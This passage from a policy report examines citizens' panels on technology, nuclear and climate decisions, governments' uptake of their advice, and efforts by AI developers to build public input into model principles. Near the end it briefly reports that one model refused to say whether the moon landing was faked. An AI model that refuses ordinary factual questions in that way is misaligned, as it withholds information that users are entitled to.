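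| Use | System A: worse than a human expert, full explanation | System B: as good as an expert, partial explanation | System C: better than an expert, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Handling offenders in the criminal justice system | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors had sensible reasons for treating medicine differently. A stroke patient needs a fast, correct diagnosis and seldom asks how the doctor reached it. An explanation can help a rejected job applicant do better next time, or help an offender understand what has to change. Jurors also worried more about bias outside medicine, because past decisions about applicants and offenders are often subjective. Some, however, thought software might be less biased than people.

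Some jurors found weaknesses in the medical systems too. They pointed out that only people who are well enough receive a donated kidney, so the records contain little about sicker patients who might also have benefited. This is a real problem in machine learning, because a system cannot easily learn how a treatment would have affected people who never received it.

The contrast between the jurors' votes on medicine and criminal justice may partly reflect the witnesses they heard. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke patients, who could describe the harm a wrong decision can do. For criminal justice, they heard from experts but no one who had been subject to such a system. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge this. A former prisoner might have made jurors care more about explanations, or told them that a correct decision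 matters most.

The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to make the options clearly different, and they assumed that making a system explainable must reduce its accuracy. But a simple, explainable model is sometimes as accurate as a complicated one. A jury considering a real police system would first need to know whether making it explainable would reduce its accuracy.

The two juries had the same facilitators, materials and witnesses, so comparing their answers was a useful check. They gave similar answers on three of the four uses but differed on job applicants. Manchester's jurors gave six votes to each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose system B. If the two groups had held the same views, a gap that large in the vote for system B would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time, although finding one such gap in four comparisons is less surprising. The three matching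 results do not show what jurors would have concluded after hearing other witnesses.

### Recent experiments on AI

Newer studies measure more closely when people change their minds. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a workshop on AI run with vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project. The organisers used Polis, an opinion-mapping program, to find the five statements that most divided people online, and participants then discussed them. The discussion narrowed disagreement overall, but only 30 per cent of participants changed their answer on whether to let the market deal with AI's effects on industry. Views that rest on political principle may be harder to change with information.

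*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) recorded participants' opinions at the start, after each person had reflected alone, and after group discussion, to separate the effects of reflection from those of discussion. Some participants reflected with an AI system that asked them questions and, if they asked it for facts, suggested looking them up. More of these participants than of the others later said they had looked up outside information. This is again a self-report, but it describes what they did rather than how much they thought they knew.

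Two participants in this experiment discussed live face recognition. Both began with the strongest possible opposition, on the ground that passers-by cannot consent or opt out. By contrast, two people who discussed work requirements for Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, began by admitting that they knew too little about the policy. Two pairs are too few to generalise from, but organisers should probably expect people to arrive at a panel on police cameras with firmer views than they have on most technical subjects.

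A ministry short of time cannot yet use AI agents in place of citizens to learn what an informed public would think. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested AI agents against a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which South Koreans considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The agents had the survey records of real participants but still failed to reproduce either the panel's opening opinions or its later changes. Letting the agents debate did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than letting each one reason alone.

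### Who chooses the options and the witnesses

A panel can reason well about the wrong question. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that deliberative polls limit participants to options defined by others. NASA's forums had this limit too. The team wanted to discuss how to capture an asteroid and avoided asking why, partly because the mission was already controversial.

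The organisers of the NASA forums came to agree that they had framed the question too narrowly. According to Kaplan and colleagues, they now begin with groups of 15 to 20 people who receive almost no briefing and talk about their own hopes and concerns. The organisers then introduce the experts' issues and use both sets of concerns to design the main event. In later projects, on driverless cars and on research into reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, they also let participants answer that "we should not" go ahead.

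In 2017, open groups on driverless cars in two Maryland cities raised many of the issues that experts had already written about, as well as some new ones, and ranked them differently. Such groups allow organisers to see which opinions appear only after a briefing, but not whether the briefing misled people or taught them something. To find out how much the framing of the question matters, organisers would have to randomly assign similar panels to different versions of it and compare the results.

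Critics also suspect that members follow whoever explains best. Hennen describes a version of this charge in which expert knowledge overwhelms ordinary people's own way of thinking and the experts' view prevails. In reply, Hennen cites a series of studies which found that lay people could handle expert knowledge rationally and use it to justify their own ethical positions. Some changed their minds and others did not, which suggests that they were not simply deferring to the experts.

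Organisers have tried to limit experts' personal influence. At the NASA forums, participants submitted questions and read the answers on a screen, so an engineer's charm could not sway them. The separation was not complete, since one participant remembered chatting with a NASA representative during the coffee break.

None of this tests the suspicion directly. An experiment could give two sets of panels the same evidence for and against a surveillance system, but have a fluent speaker present the case for it to one set and a dull speaker to the other. If the fluent speaker won many more votes, the panels would be judging the presentation. Ministers and legislators should take the same test, because they also depend on briefings about subjects they never studied. They have advantages that a panel lacks, such as permanent staff and the chance to call a witness back a year later if the witness's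 prediction has failed.

### Facts for experts and values for the public

Supporters of assemblies often answer doubts about the public's competence by proposing that experts establish the facts and the public decide what matters. Xiyue's four tasks depend on a division like this. But, as Habermas argued, in a real decision experts and the public each need the other's answer before they can give their own.

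Experts make value judgments when they decide what to measure. Sclove's example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from 1972 to 1995. Its reports seemed objective, but they routinely covered economic growth and efficiency and gave less attention to matters such as satisfaction at work. A police evaluator who counts the arrests that follow an alert, but not the hours innocent people spend in custody, makes the same kind of choice, even if every figure is correct.

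Experts also need values to decide when the evidence is good enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists should be surer of a hypothesis before accepting it when the consequences of being wrong are worse. An engineer who declares a system "reliable" after 1,000 trials has decided that the remaining risk is tolerable. That decision may be reasonable for software that sorts a police force's post but reckless for software that selects targets.

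The public's values depend on what people believe about the facts. The British jurors had been told that system C was the most accurate in criminal justice, but some didn't accept this. One doubted that AI could detect something as abstract as the potential to reoffend, and another thought accuracy mattered less "because the data [are] so subjective anyway". They had a point, since software trained on police records may predict very well whom the police will arrest again and much less well who will commit another crime. Some jurors may therefore have voted for explanations because they didn't believe the accuracy figures. A ministry that treated the vote purely as a statement of values might wrongly conclude that a better-tested system would be just as unpopular.

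### Screening ten million people for a hundred threats

A threshold for a screening system shows how far the work can be divided. Suppose software screens 10 million people, of whom 100 are planning an attack. It catches 99 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The number of alerts is then:

- real threats: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- innocent people: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

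Only 99 of about 10,099 alerts are real, so a person the system flags is innocent about 99 times out of 100, because innocent people vastly outnumber attackers. The agency could still truthfully say that the system catches 99 per cent of attackers, and many listeners would conclude that a person it flags is almost certainly dangerous.

Experts make this mistake too. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues gave a similar problem about a medical test to 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals, and only 11 answered correctly. Psychologists have since found that people do better with counts than with percentages. A panel should therefore see the numbers as 99 real alerts out of 10,099.

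Engineers can make the system stricter. Suppose the stricter setting catches 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of everyone else:

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers caught, out of 100 | 99 | 90 |
| Innocent people flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Alerts that are real | 1 in 102 | 1 in 12 |

The loose setting catches nine more attackers and flags 9,000 more innocent people, or 1,000 for each extra attacker. As with the street cameras, the value judgment is whether catching one more attacker justifies that many false alerts. Someone who would accept only 200 should choose the strict setting. Panel members can discuss that limit as well as any statistician, and may know more about what it is like to be wrongly suspected.

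To judge this, members have to know what an alert leads to. A thousand people might reasonably put up with a two-minute check of their records to stop one bombing, but not with a thousand armed raids. They also need to know what kind of attack the system is looking for, and whether the false alerts fall mostly on one ethnic or religious group. If the same few people are flagged every month, the total number of false alerts understates the harm to them.

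Members also have to ask how many alerts the agency can investigate. Suppose each alert takes ten hours and the agency has ten investigators who each work 1,700 hours a year. They can examine 1,700 alerts a year. At the strict setting, they get through all 1,090 alerts and find 90 attackers. At the loose setting, they reach only about a sixth of the alerts and, if they take them in order of arrival, find about 17 attackers. The strict setting is then better for both security and liberty, but a panel that had heard only about error rates could still think it had to choose between them. The trade-off would return if the agency hired more investigators or could reliably put the most suspicious cases first.

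Lay judgment fails when members have to decide whether to believe the numbers. Attackers are rare, so the agency may have few known cases on which to test its software. If it tested 20 and the system caught them all, the true detection rate could still be much lower, because a system that catches only 86 per cent of attackers would pass the same test about one time in 20. Nobody knows how many attackers there are. If there are 10 rather than 100, the loose setting produces about 10 real alerts among 10,000 false ones, or roughly one in 1,000. Attackers may also learn what the software looks for and avoid it. Common sense and a good facilitator will not settle these questions, and a minister would need a statistician's help too.

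A panel could have its own statistician, if the agency let that person see the data, and could attach conditions to its advice. For example, it might accept the loose setting only while alerts lead to nothing worse than a records check and independent auditors confirm at least one real threat in every 200 alerts. The panel would not have to guess how many attackers there were, because the permission would lapse if there were too few for the system to meet the second condition. The system would meet it with 100 attackers but not with 10.

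## What governments have done with the recommendations

A panel can attach conditions to its advice, but the government decides whether to honour them. It may adopt the recommendations, alter them, ignore them, or adopt them and later change course. Researchers call the government's response uptake. Lay panels have advised on technology since 1987, and they have helped to restart work on two nuclear reactors and to stop a nuclear waste dump. More often, governments have adopted the parts that suited them, and researchers have struggled to tell how much the panel influenced those decisions.

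### Denmark's parliament and its lay panels

The Danish Board of Technology held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, and timed it to coincide with a debate in parliament. *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology?* (Levidow, 2009) reports that parliament accepted one of the lay panel's key recommendations and voted to exclude animals from the national gene-technology research programme for 1987 to 1990. Few lay panels on technology have had such a direct result.

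Parliament was already sympathetic to the panel, however. In 1986 its "green" majority had banned the release of genetically modified organisms unless enough was known about the ecological consequences. Parliament had also paid for a public information campaign, and some of the money went to environmental groups and trade unions. Over the next three years, the board and an adult education association supported more than 500 local meetings on biotechnology. Levidow thinks the conference influenced regulation mainly through this wider debate, because members of parliament began to question regulators about issues such as herbicide use.

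A panel in 1999 wanted measures to stop a few companies from controlling genetically modified products. Levidow describes how the authorities turned such demands into stricter rules on biological risk. They responded to the concerns that regulators already knew how to handle, but did little about who should control the technology.

*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) is the main early study of the conferences' influence. Joss surveyed Danish members of parliament by post, interviewed some of them at length and polled the public on whether they had heard of the conferences. He concluded that lay participation can help elected institutions assess a technology but cannot do it for them, and that it is more likely to work where civil society is strong and articulate. In the 1980s, Denmark had environmental groups that could press the panel's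 points after the conference ended, but few groups outside government know enough about a military AI system to do the same.

### Twelve responses to animal transplants

Lay panels that dealt with different technologies in different decades are hard to compare. CIT-PART, a research project that the European Union funded from 2009 to 2012, avoided this problem by studying how nine countries, the Holy See, the European Commission and the OECD dealt with a single technology around the year 2000. That technology was xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs, tissues or cells into people. It could relieve the shortage of donor organs, but an animal virus might spread from the patient to the wider public.

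*Decision-making on Complex and Sensitive Issues* (Lang and Griessler, 2013), a record of the project's final workshop, reports that only Canada, the Netherlands and Switzerland held full lay assessments. The researchers looked for combinations of conditions associated with an effect on policy, but they could not establish that the panels had any direct effect. The national outcomes help to explain why, since countries adopted similar policies with and without consulting the public. The Netherlands imposed a moratorium on clinical research after a public consultation, and Sweden did much the same on the advice of experts. Switzerland, which held a lay panel, and Britain, which did not, both allowed research with a permit. Canada never declared a moratorium, but nobody applied to run a clinical trial there after the consultation. The consultation may have had little to do with this, since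 funding and scientific interest in the field were declining at the time.

Some governments had made their decisions before the lay panel finished. The Swiss panel seems to have had the closest ties to lawmakers, because parliament has given its organiser, TA-Swiss, a mandate to study new technologies. Sergio Bellucci of TA-Swiss told the workshop that members of parliament often referred to its work while making the transplant law, though he was describing his own organisation's influence. The Dutch and Canadian organisers had weaker ties to lawmakers. *Participatory technology assessment*, an EU summary of the project published by CORDIS, reports that the few public exercises started by academics had no impact on policy.

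CIT-PART's researchers also listed what helps a panel gain influence. The issue has to be a public controversy, or look likely to become one. The political system has to be open to unusual sources of advice, and somebody has to push for a panel. Good experience with earlier panels also helps. Narrow framing, policymakers who already have an agenda, and the slow pace of participation compared with politics all reduce a panel's influence. Janus Hansen, a member of the project, pointed out that a panel is only worth holding if it adds something to ordinary politics, but that the more it differs from ordinary politics, the harder it is for a government to use.

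### South Korea's two reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to scrap two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The project was 28.8 per cent complete and had already cost 1.6 trillion won (about $1.4 billion). When work stopped that summer, critics complained about the wasted money and lost jobs. Moon's government referred the decision to a deliberative poll, and he promised in advance to accept the result, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2017).

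According to Participedia, an online encyclopaedia of public participation, a committee of nine ran the process, chosen from candidates nominated by academic institutions. The committee surveyed 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were willing to take part, and chose 500 of these by sex, age and existing opinion on the reactors. Over a month, the participants received 11 video lectures and a 70-page book in which each side wrote its own chapter. The opponents' chapter came first in half the copies and the supporters' in the other half. The participants then met for three days in October, and 471 took part in the final vote. Many complained that an hour was too short for a discussion among nine or ten people.

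They voted by 59.5 to 40.5 per cent to finish the reactors. Power Magazine reported that 53.2 per cent wanted less nuclear power in the long run, 35.5 per cent wanted the same amount and 9.7 per cent wanted more. Two days after the result, Moon accepted both answers. Construction would resume, but the government would approve no new reactors.

The first answer, to finish building the reactors, has lasted. Shin-Kori 5, now called Saeul 3, produced its first sustained chain reaction on 12 April 2026, according to Power Magazine's *Saeul 3’s Nine-Year Nuclear Odyssey to Operation* (2026). Operator error and a steam leak then interrupted its tests, and a decision on the second reactor's licence was due in December 2026. The preference for less nuclear power did not last as government policy. A national plan from February 2025 included two more large reactors, according to World Nuclear Association's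 *South Korea* (2026). The current government confirmed them in January 2026, after two policy forums and surveys that found majority support, which The Asia Business Daily called the "de facto foundation" of the decision. Opinion may well have moved since 2017, so the reversal was not necessarily undemocratic, but a finished reactor is much harder to undo than a policy. In September 2026 the government began another three-month public deliberation, on the role of nuclear power in its energy plan up to 2040.

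Moon's motives are open to interpretation. Some commentators thought that stopping construction first had put pressure on the panel to vote no. By contrast, The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* describes the exercise partly as a way to end the controversy. If Moon had come to regret an expensive promise, he might have welcomed an excuse to break it. Even so, the panel voted against his campaign promise, and he carried out its decision.

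### South Australia's nuclear waste

In May 2016 a royal commission of inquiry recommended that South Australia store other countries' nuclear waste for money. The state would import 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste, which the commission thought could earn it more than A$100 billion. The state's premier, Jay Weatherill, favoured public deliberation and wanted the community's view to be central to the final decision.

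A first jury of about 50 people chose the parts of the inquiry's report that the state needed to discuss. Officials then held over 200 public sessions, according to World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*. A second jury of 328 people later met for six days over three weekends to say under what circumstances, "if any", the state could take the waste. On 6 November, about two-thirds of them said it should not take the waste under any circumstances.

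Lyn Carson reviewed what went wrong in *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, written for the newDemocracy Foundation, which oversaw the process. Carson explains that the government agency had distributed material that seemed to sell the plan, and jurors arrived believing that the government was pushing them towards it. The first briefing covered the inquiry's procedures, although people wanted to know what the state would build. The timetable was too tight. Some opponents wore red dots on their name tags to signal "no", and about 30 comments from other jurors mentioned feeling intimidated. Carson still thinks the jury's report contained insights that neither the inquiry nor 40,000 online comments had produced.

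SBS's *Nuclear dump 'too complex for SA jury'* reports that Nigel McBride, a business leader, said the subject was too complicated for a jury. Distrust of the government explains the result at least as well. Jurors who doubted that the state would handle the money and the waste honestly had a reason to refuse, no matter what the engineers told them.

Within days of the verdict, the opposition Liberal Party came out against the plan, which needed support from both main parties to be carried through over several decades. Weatherill kept open the possibility of a referendum, and a speaker in the Parliament of South Australia's *Parliamentary Procedure* (2017) complained of six months in "limbo". In June 2017 Weatherill declared the plan dead and ruled out a referendum even if he won the next election. Asked whether he regretted relying on a jury, he said, "No, I believe in democracy" (Richardson,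 2017, *“There’s no foreseeable opportunity for this”: Jay declares nuke dump “dead”*). The jury clearly contributed to the plan's defeat, though the loss of opposition support might have been enough by itself.

### France's 149 proposals

President Emmanuel Macron announced the French climate convention in April 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests that had begun over a fuel tax. Its 150 members had to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They met for seven sessions from October 2019 to June 2020, and technical and legal experts helped them work out their proposals. Macron promised that the most developed ones would go "sans filtre" (without a filter) to a referendum, to a vote in parliament or directly into regulation, according to Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020).

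The convention delivered 149 proposals. Eight days later, Macron rejected three of them: a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour, a 4 per cent levy on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. He committed to the other 146, but counts of how many were carried out differ.

In December 2020 the campaign network Réseau Action Climat declared the promise broken in *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020). It accused the government of delaying or weakening proposals that the government had not formally rejected. It also identified twelve proposals that the government counted as wholly or partly done but that were missing from the budget bill, where the network thought they belonged. One concerned compostable packaging made from plant materials. According to the network's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, the government answered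 that its recovery plan included €80 million to help local councils deal with organic waste. That money might support composting, but that isn't the same as promoting a new kind of packaging.

The members had wanted a new crime of "ecocide" for serious environmental damage, but the government turned it into a lesser offence. They gave that measure an average mark of 2.7 out of ten, according to Natura Sciences. A source at the environment ministry replied that the government had been open about such disagreements.

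*Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), the most systematic recent count, found that 20 per cent of the recommendations had been implemented and another 51 per cent had been implemented in a modified form. That is roughly 30 proposals implemented as written, 76 implemented with changes and 43 not implemented. A minister could therefore say that France had acted on 71 per cent of them, but a disappointed member who counted modified proposals as broken promises could say that the government had kept its word on 20 per cent.

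Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed recommendations. Several proposals were new to the established political debate, so the convention had some influence on the agenda even where the government did not follow its recommendations.

Macron's promise was hard to keep from the start, because a president can send a proposal to parliament without a filter, but parliament is free to amend or reject it. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, calls the convention a cautionary tale of a state promising what it could not deliver. The members also had no formal way to demand an explanation. In May 2021 the member of parliament Paula Forteza submitted a written question about the promise to the environment minister on a citizen's behalf. She renewed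 it the following January, and it lapsed in June 2022 when the parliamentary term ended.

### Ireland's referendums

Irish assemblies have the best-known record of changing the law. They considered marriage and abortion, which are moral questions more than technical ones, but their record shows that recommendations can lead to legal change when a procedure for acting on them already exists. Any amendment to Ireland's constitution needs the approval of parliament and then of the voters.

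Ireland's Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 had 66 citizens chosen by lottery, 33 politicians and a chair. Seventy-nine per cent of its members supported same-sex marriage, as did 62 per cent of voters in a referendum in May 2015. On the same day, voters overwhelmingly rejected another of its recommendations, to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21. The convention also recommended lowering the voting age. The government promised a referendum on that but later dropped the plan.

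In 2016 Ireland's parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 citizens and a chair, and abortion was its first subject. In April 2017, 64 per cent of the members who voted supported allowing abortion for any reason, which went further than most politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee examined the assembly's report and recommended access on request up to 12 weeks of pregnancy. In May 2018, 66 per cent of voters approved removing the constitutional ban, and the new law adopted the committee's 12-week limit.

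A later Irish assembly, on gender equality, led to two referendums in March 2024 on the constitution's wording about the family and about care. Voters rejected the family amendment by 68 per cent and the care amendment by 74 per cent. The government had weakened the duty to support carers that the assembly proposed, so the care vote was partly a judgement on the government's wording. Ireland's assemblies have never had the final say, and the public has sometimes overruled them. Everyone had a vote on the abortion decision, which makes it easier to claim that the public accepted it.

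### Why uptake is hard to measure

Česnulaitytė's OECD survey had follow-up data for 55 mini-publics up to 2019. In about three-quarters of them, the authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. The share may be lower across the whole survey, because most of the processes had no such data and an authority with a good record has more reason to publish it. Galván Labrador and Zografos (2024) say in *Empowerment and disempowerment in climate assemblies* that climate assemblies have struggled to influence policy.

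Simple percentages also give every recommendation equal weight. Suppose an assembly makes ten recommendations about police face recognition. Nine concern signs, staff training and annual reports, and the tenth would require a judge's permission before each use. A police force that adopts the first nine can report 90 per cent uptake and still use the cameras whenever it likes. Partial adoption makes the problem worse, because someone has to decide whether requiring a senior officer's permission instead modifies the tenth recommendation or rejects it.

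Governments also take credit for what they were going to do anyway. To measure a panel's effect, researchers would need to know what the government would have done without it. They can seldom find a close comparison. CIT-PART found one between the Netherlands and Sweden, which had reached similar results although only one of them had held a lay exercise.

Governments' choice of subjects also biases the uptake figures. A government that could predict what panels would say about 100 decisions might commission panels only on the 30 where it would welcome the answer, then follow every recommendation. The recorded uptake would be 100 per cent, although the panels had changed nothing. Real governments can't predict so well, but Carson writes that they commission deliberation only when it is both "good politics and good policy". Counting adopted proposals can also understate the influence of deliberation,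 because it misses the effects that the French convention and the first Danish conference had on public debate.

Cases in which a panel contradicted the government that commissioned it are therefore better evidence than any average. Moon reversed his policy, and Weatherill eventually gave up a plan his government had spent months promoting. These two cases show that a panel can change an expensive technical decision, but not how often this happens.

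### The charge of token consultation

Critics suspect that governments use panels to win acceptance for decisions they have already made. Levidow's example is a German assessment of herbicide-resistant crops in 1991–92, funded by the research ministry, which was promoting biotechnology. The organisers refused to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds. They also accepted that the technology would go ahead unless its critics could prove a relevant risk. The assessment was not a mini-public, because its roughly 50 participants came from companies, regulators, environmental groups and other organisations, but the organisers' choices would have had the same effect on one.

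The environmental groups fell into what Levidow calls a "participation trap". They could stay and lend credibility to a process that excluded their main argument, or leave and lose their influence over its findings. They left before the end, complaining, among other things, about the time it took to comment on long expert reports. The coordinator, Wolfgang van den Daele, answered that people who present their position as scientific must be ready to have it tested. That was a fair demand about the risks, but it did not explain why the process left out the alternatives.

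The same thing could easily happen with state-run AI. A police force might sign a contract for face-recognition cameras and then ask an assembly which safeguards it wants. Whatever the assembly answered, the force could announce that the public had helped design the system. In *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*, the anti-nuclear campaigner Green made a similar accusation, describing Weatherill's jury as part of an attempt to "manufacture support" for the dump.

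That jury is also the best evidence against the charge. If the government was trying to manufacture support, it failed, and Carson cites the result as proof that a government cannot control a jury's conclusions. Carson, as an organiser, has an interest in saying so, but the vote supports the point regardless of who makes it. The South Korean panel was just as free to disappoint the president. But both panels could reject the project before them, and both met while a rejection could still stop it. Their example does not answer the charge for an assembly that can only choose safeguards for a system the government has already bought.

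A ministry that commissions a panel could make the accusation easier to test. Before the first meeting, it could publish how it would respond to each likely answer, including outright rejection, and promise to sign no contract until the panel had reported. If it refused, critics would have good grounds for suspicion.

### What a defence or intelligence agency could promise

| | Promise beforehand | Question | Next step | Result |
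|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | To accept the panel's answer | Whether to finish two reactors | A government decision within days | Reactors resumed |
| South Australia | To make the public's view central | Whether, and on what terms, to store foreign waste | None fixed | Plan dropped after seven months |
| France | To pass proposals on "without a filter" | How to cut emissions by 40 per cent | Regulation, a bill or a referendum | A fifth adopted as written |
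| Ireland, on abortion | To send the report to a parliamentary committee | Whether to change one article of the constitution | The committee, then parliament and a referendum | Ban removed |

A generous promise was clearly not enough. Macron made one of the most generous that any assembly has received, but it covered 149 proposals affecting many ministries and industries. Moon's promise covered one building site, and everyone could tell whether he had kept it. The Irish government promised less than either, but its assembly's report still led to a vote because the procedure was already in place. Four cases can't show which condition matters most, particularly as South Korea met several at once.

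Asking a narrow question is probably the easiest condition for a security agency to meet. A minister can accept or refuse the answer to a question like "May the police use live face recognition at demonstrations?" But the agency could pick a question that hardly affects its work, so it would be better for a parliamentary committee to set the question.

A minister could also promise to accept the panel's recommendations, or at least to respond to them by a fixed date. That promise alone would be weak for AI systems governed by executive directives, because the next minister could rewrite the directive. A legislature could strengthen it by withholding a system's funding until the ministry had replied to the panel and legislators had voted on the reply. This process would be similar to Ireland's, but without a referendum.

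The government would usually have to wait for the panel. South Korea stopped building the reactors for three months, which their owner expected to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. A police force choosing cameras could wait that long. The US Department of War wants new models in use within 30 days of their release, so it could not pause for each one, but it could hold an assembly on rules that applied to all of them.

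Trust would be much harder to establish. South Australians distrusted a state government that wanted to earn money from nuclear waste, and people have more reason to be wary of an intelligence agency that asks for approval to watch them. The agency should therefore not commission the assembly. Parliament could appoint an independent committee to run it, and critics of the system could write their own chapter of the briefing, as opponents of nuclear reactors did in South Korea.

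Even then, somebody independent would have to be allowed to check whether the agency had kept its promise. Nobody outside an intelligence agency can see the alert threshold on a classified system, so the agency could accept a recommendation in public and leave the threshold unchanged. The Shin-Kori decision was easier to verify because anyone could visit the site and see whether construction had resumed.

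## Turning public judgments into the behaviour of an AI system

An agency that accepts an assembly's recommendation still has to get its AI system to follow it. A numerical recommendation is fairly easy to carry out. If an assembly says that street cameras may flag at most one innocent person in 10,000, engineers can adjust the alert threshold until tests show that the system meets that limit. But most recommendations are expressed only in words, and a language model has no setting for "treat people with respect". Somebody has to turn the words into training material or instructions, and that person makes choices that the public never discussed.

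The work has six steps, although developers often combine or skip some of them.

| Step | What happens | Who has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Collect statements | People propose rules or judge examples | Organisers, who choose the participants, the question and the examples |
| Find agreement | A vote or a formula picks out widely supported statements | Analysts, who choose the formula and the cut-off |
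| Write principles | Staff reword statements so that a model can use them | The developer's researchers |
| Resolve conflicts | Someone decides which principle gives way | Often nobody, which leaves the matter to the model |
| Train or instruct | The principles go into training or standing instructions | The developer's engineers, and sometimes the agency |
| Test | Testers compare the model's behaviour with the principles | Whoever designs the test and sets the pass mark |

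### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, asked members of the American public to write rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

The researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not balance the sample by race. The researchers left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

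Participants used a version of Polis, the opinion-mapping program, to vote on one another's statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but they did not meet or hear witnesses.

The researchers moderated the list down to 275 statements, removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and rules that training could not carry out. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no way to report anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot, but a police force's model might well be able to send reports, and dropping the statement there would remove one of the most contentious questions from the vote.

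The researchers ranked the remaining statements by group-aware consensus, a score calculated by estimating the share of each opinion group that agrees with a statement and multiplying those shares. Polis found two groups in this case. Suppose 95 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of a group half its size support a statement. It has 77 per cent support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement with 85 per cent support in both groups scores 0.72.

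*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The score stops a large group from outvoting a smaller one only if the smaller one votes differently enough for the software to detect it. It does not protect a minority scattered across the groups. A rule that would harm 3 per cent of the people in each group, and that everyone else supports, scores 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.94, close to the highest score in the experiment (0.96).

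The researchers kept the top-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's existing list contained 95 and training was more likely to work well with a list of similar length. They merged overlapping statements and reworded them to fit a template. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, a model picks which of two possible answers better fits a principle, and further training makes answers of that kind more likely.

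Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one with the public's list and the other with Anthropic's. About half of the concepts in the two lists overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and tended to say what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

The models were about equally good at language and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. It also gave opinions on political questions less often. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's principles refused to answer.

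These differences fit the public's list, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed it. They quoted some of the public's principles to both models, and the public model tended to agree with them more, but a model can agree with a rule in conversation and still break it while doing a task.

The model also has to resolve conflicts between principles. Suppose the public tells a police model to give complete information and to protect people's privacy, and an officer asks for the home address of a witness's sister. Participants voted on each statement separately, so their 38,252 votes don't show which principle should take priority.

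### What OpenAI asked and what it changed

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec, the company's published value specification, as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. In 2025 OpenAI compared the Model Spec with public opinion by asking people to judge examples, which avoids some of the vagueness of general rules.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person saw five to 20 requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose the requests and generated the answers.

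A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. It agreed with participants about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time. The model that applied the Spec had also learned from data about human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it may have agreed with people partly for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

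OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and checked whether it improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the wording. The researcher, unlike the automated method, noticed that people would want a model to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher cannot read the answers of a million people.

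OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI's reviewers were wary of permissive rules that could enable mass manipulation, such as political persuasion aimed at individuals. OpenAI also noted that people had judged answers about erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot.

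Such caution may be sensible, since people who judge one answer at a time have no reason to consider the effects of a model giving that answer to millions of users. A deliberating panel could have considered this risk, but OpenAI's participants had no opportunity to do so. OpenAI also did not show them the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

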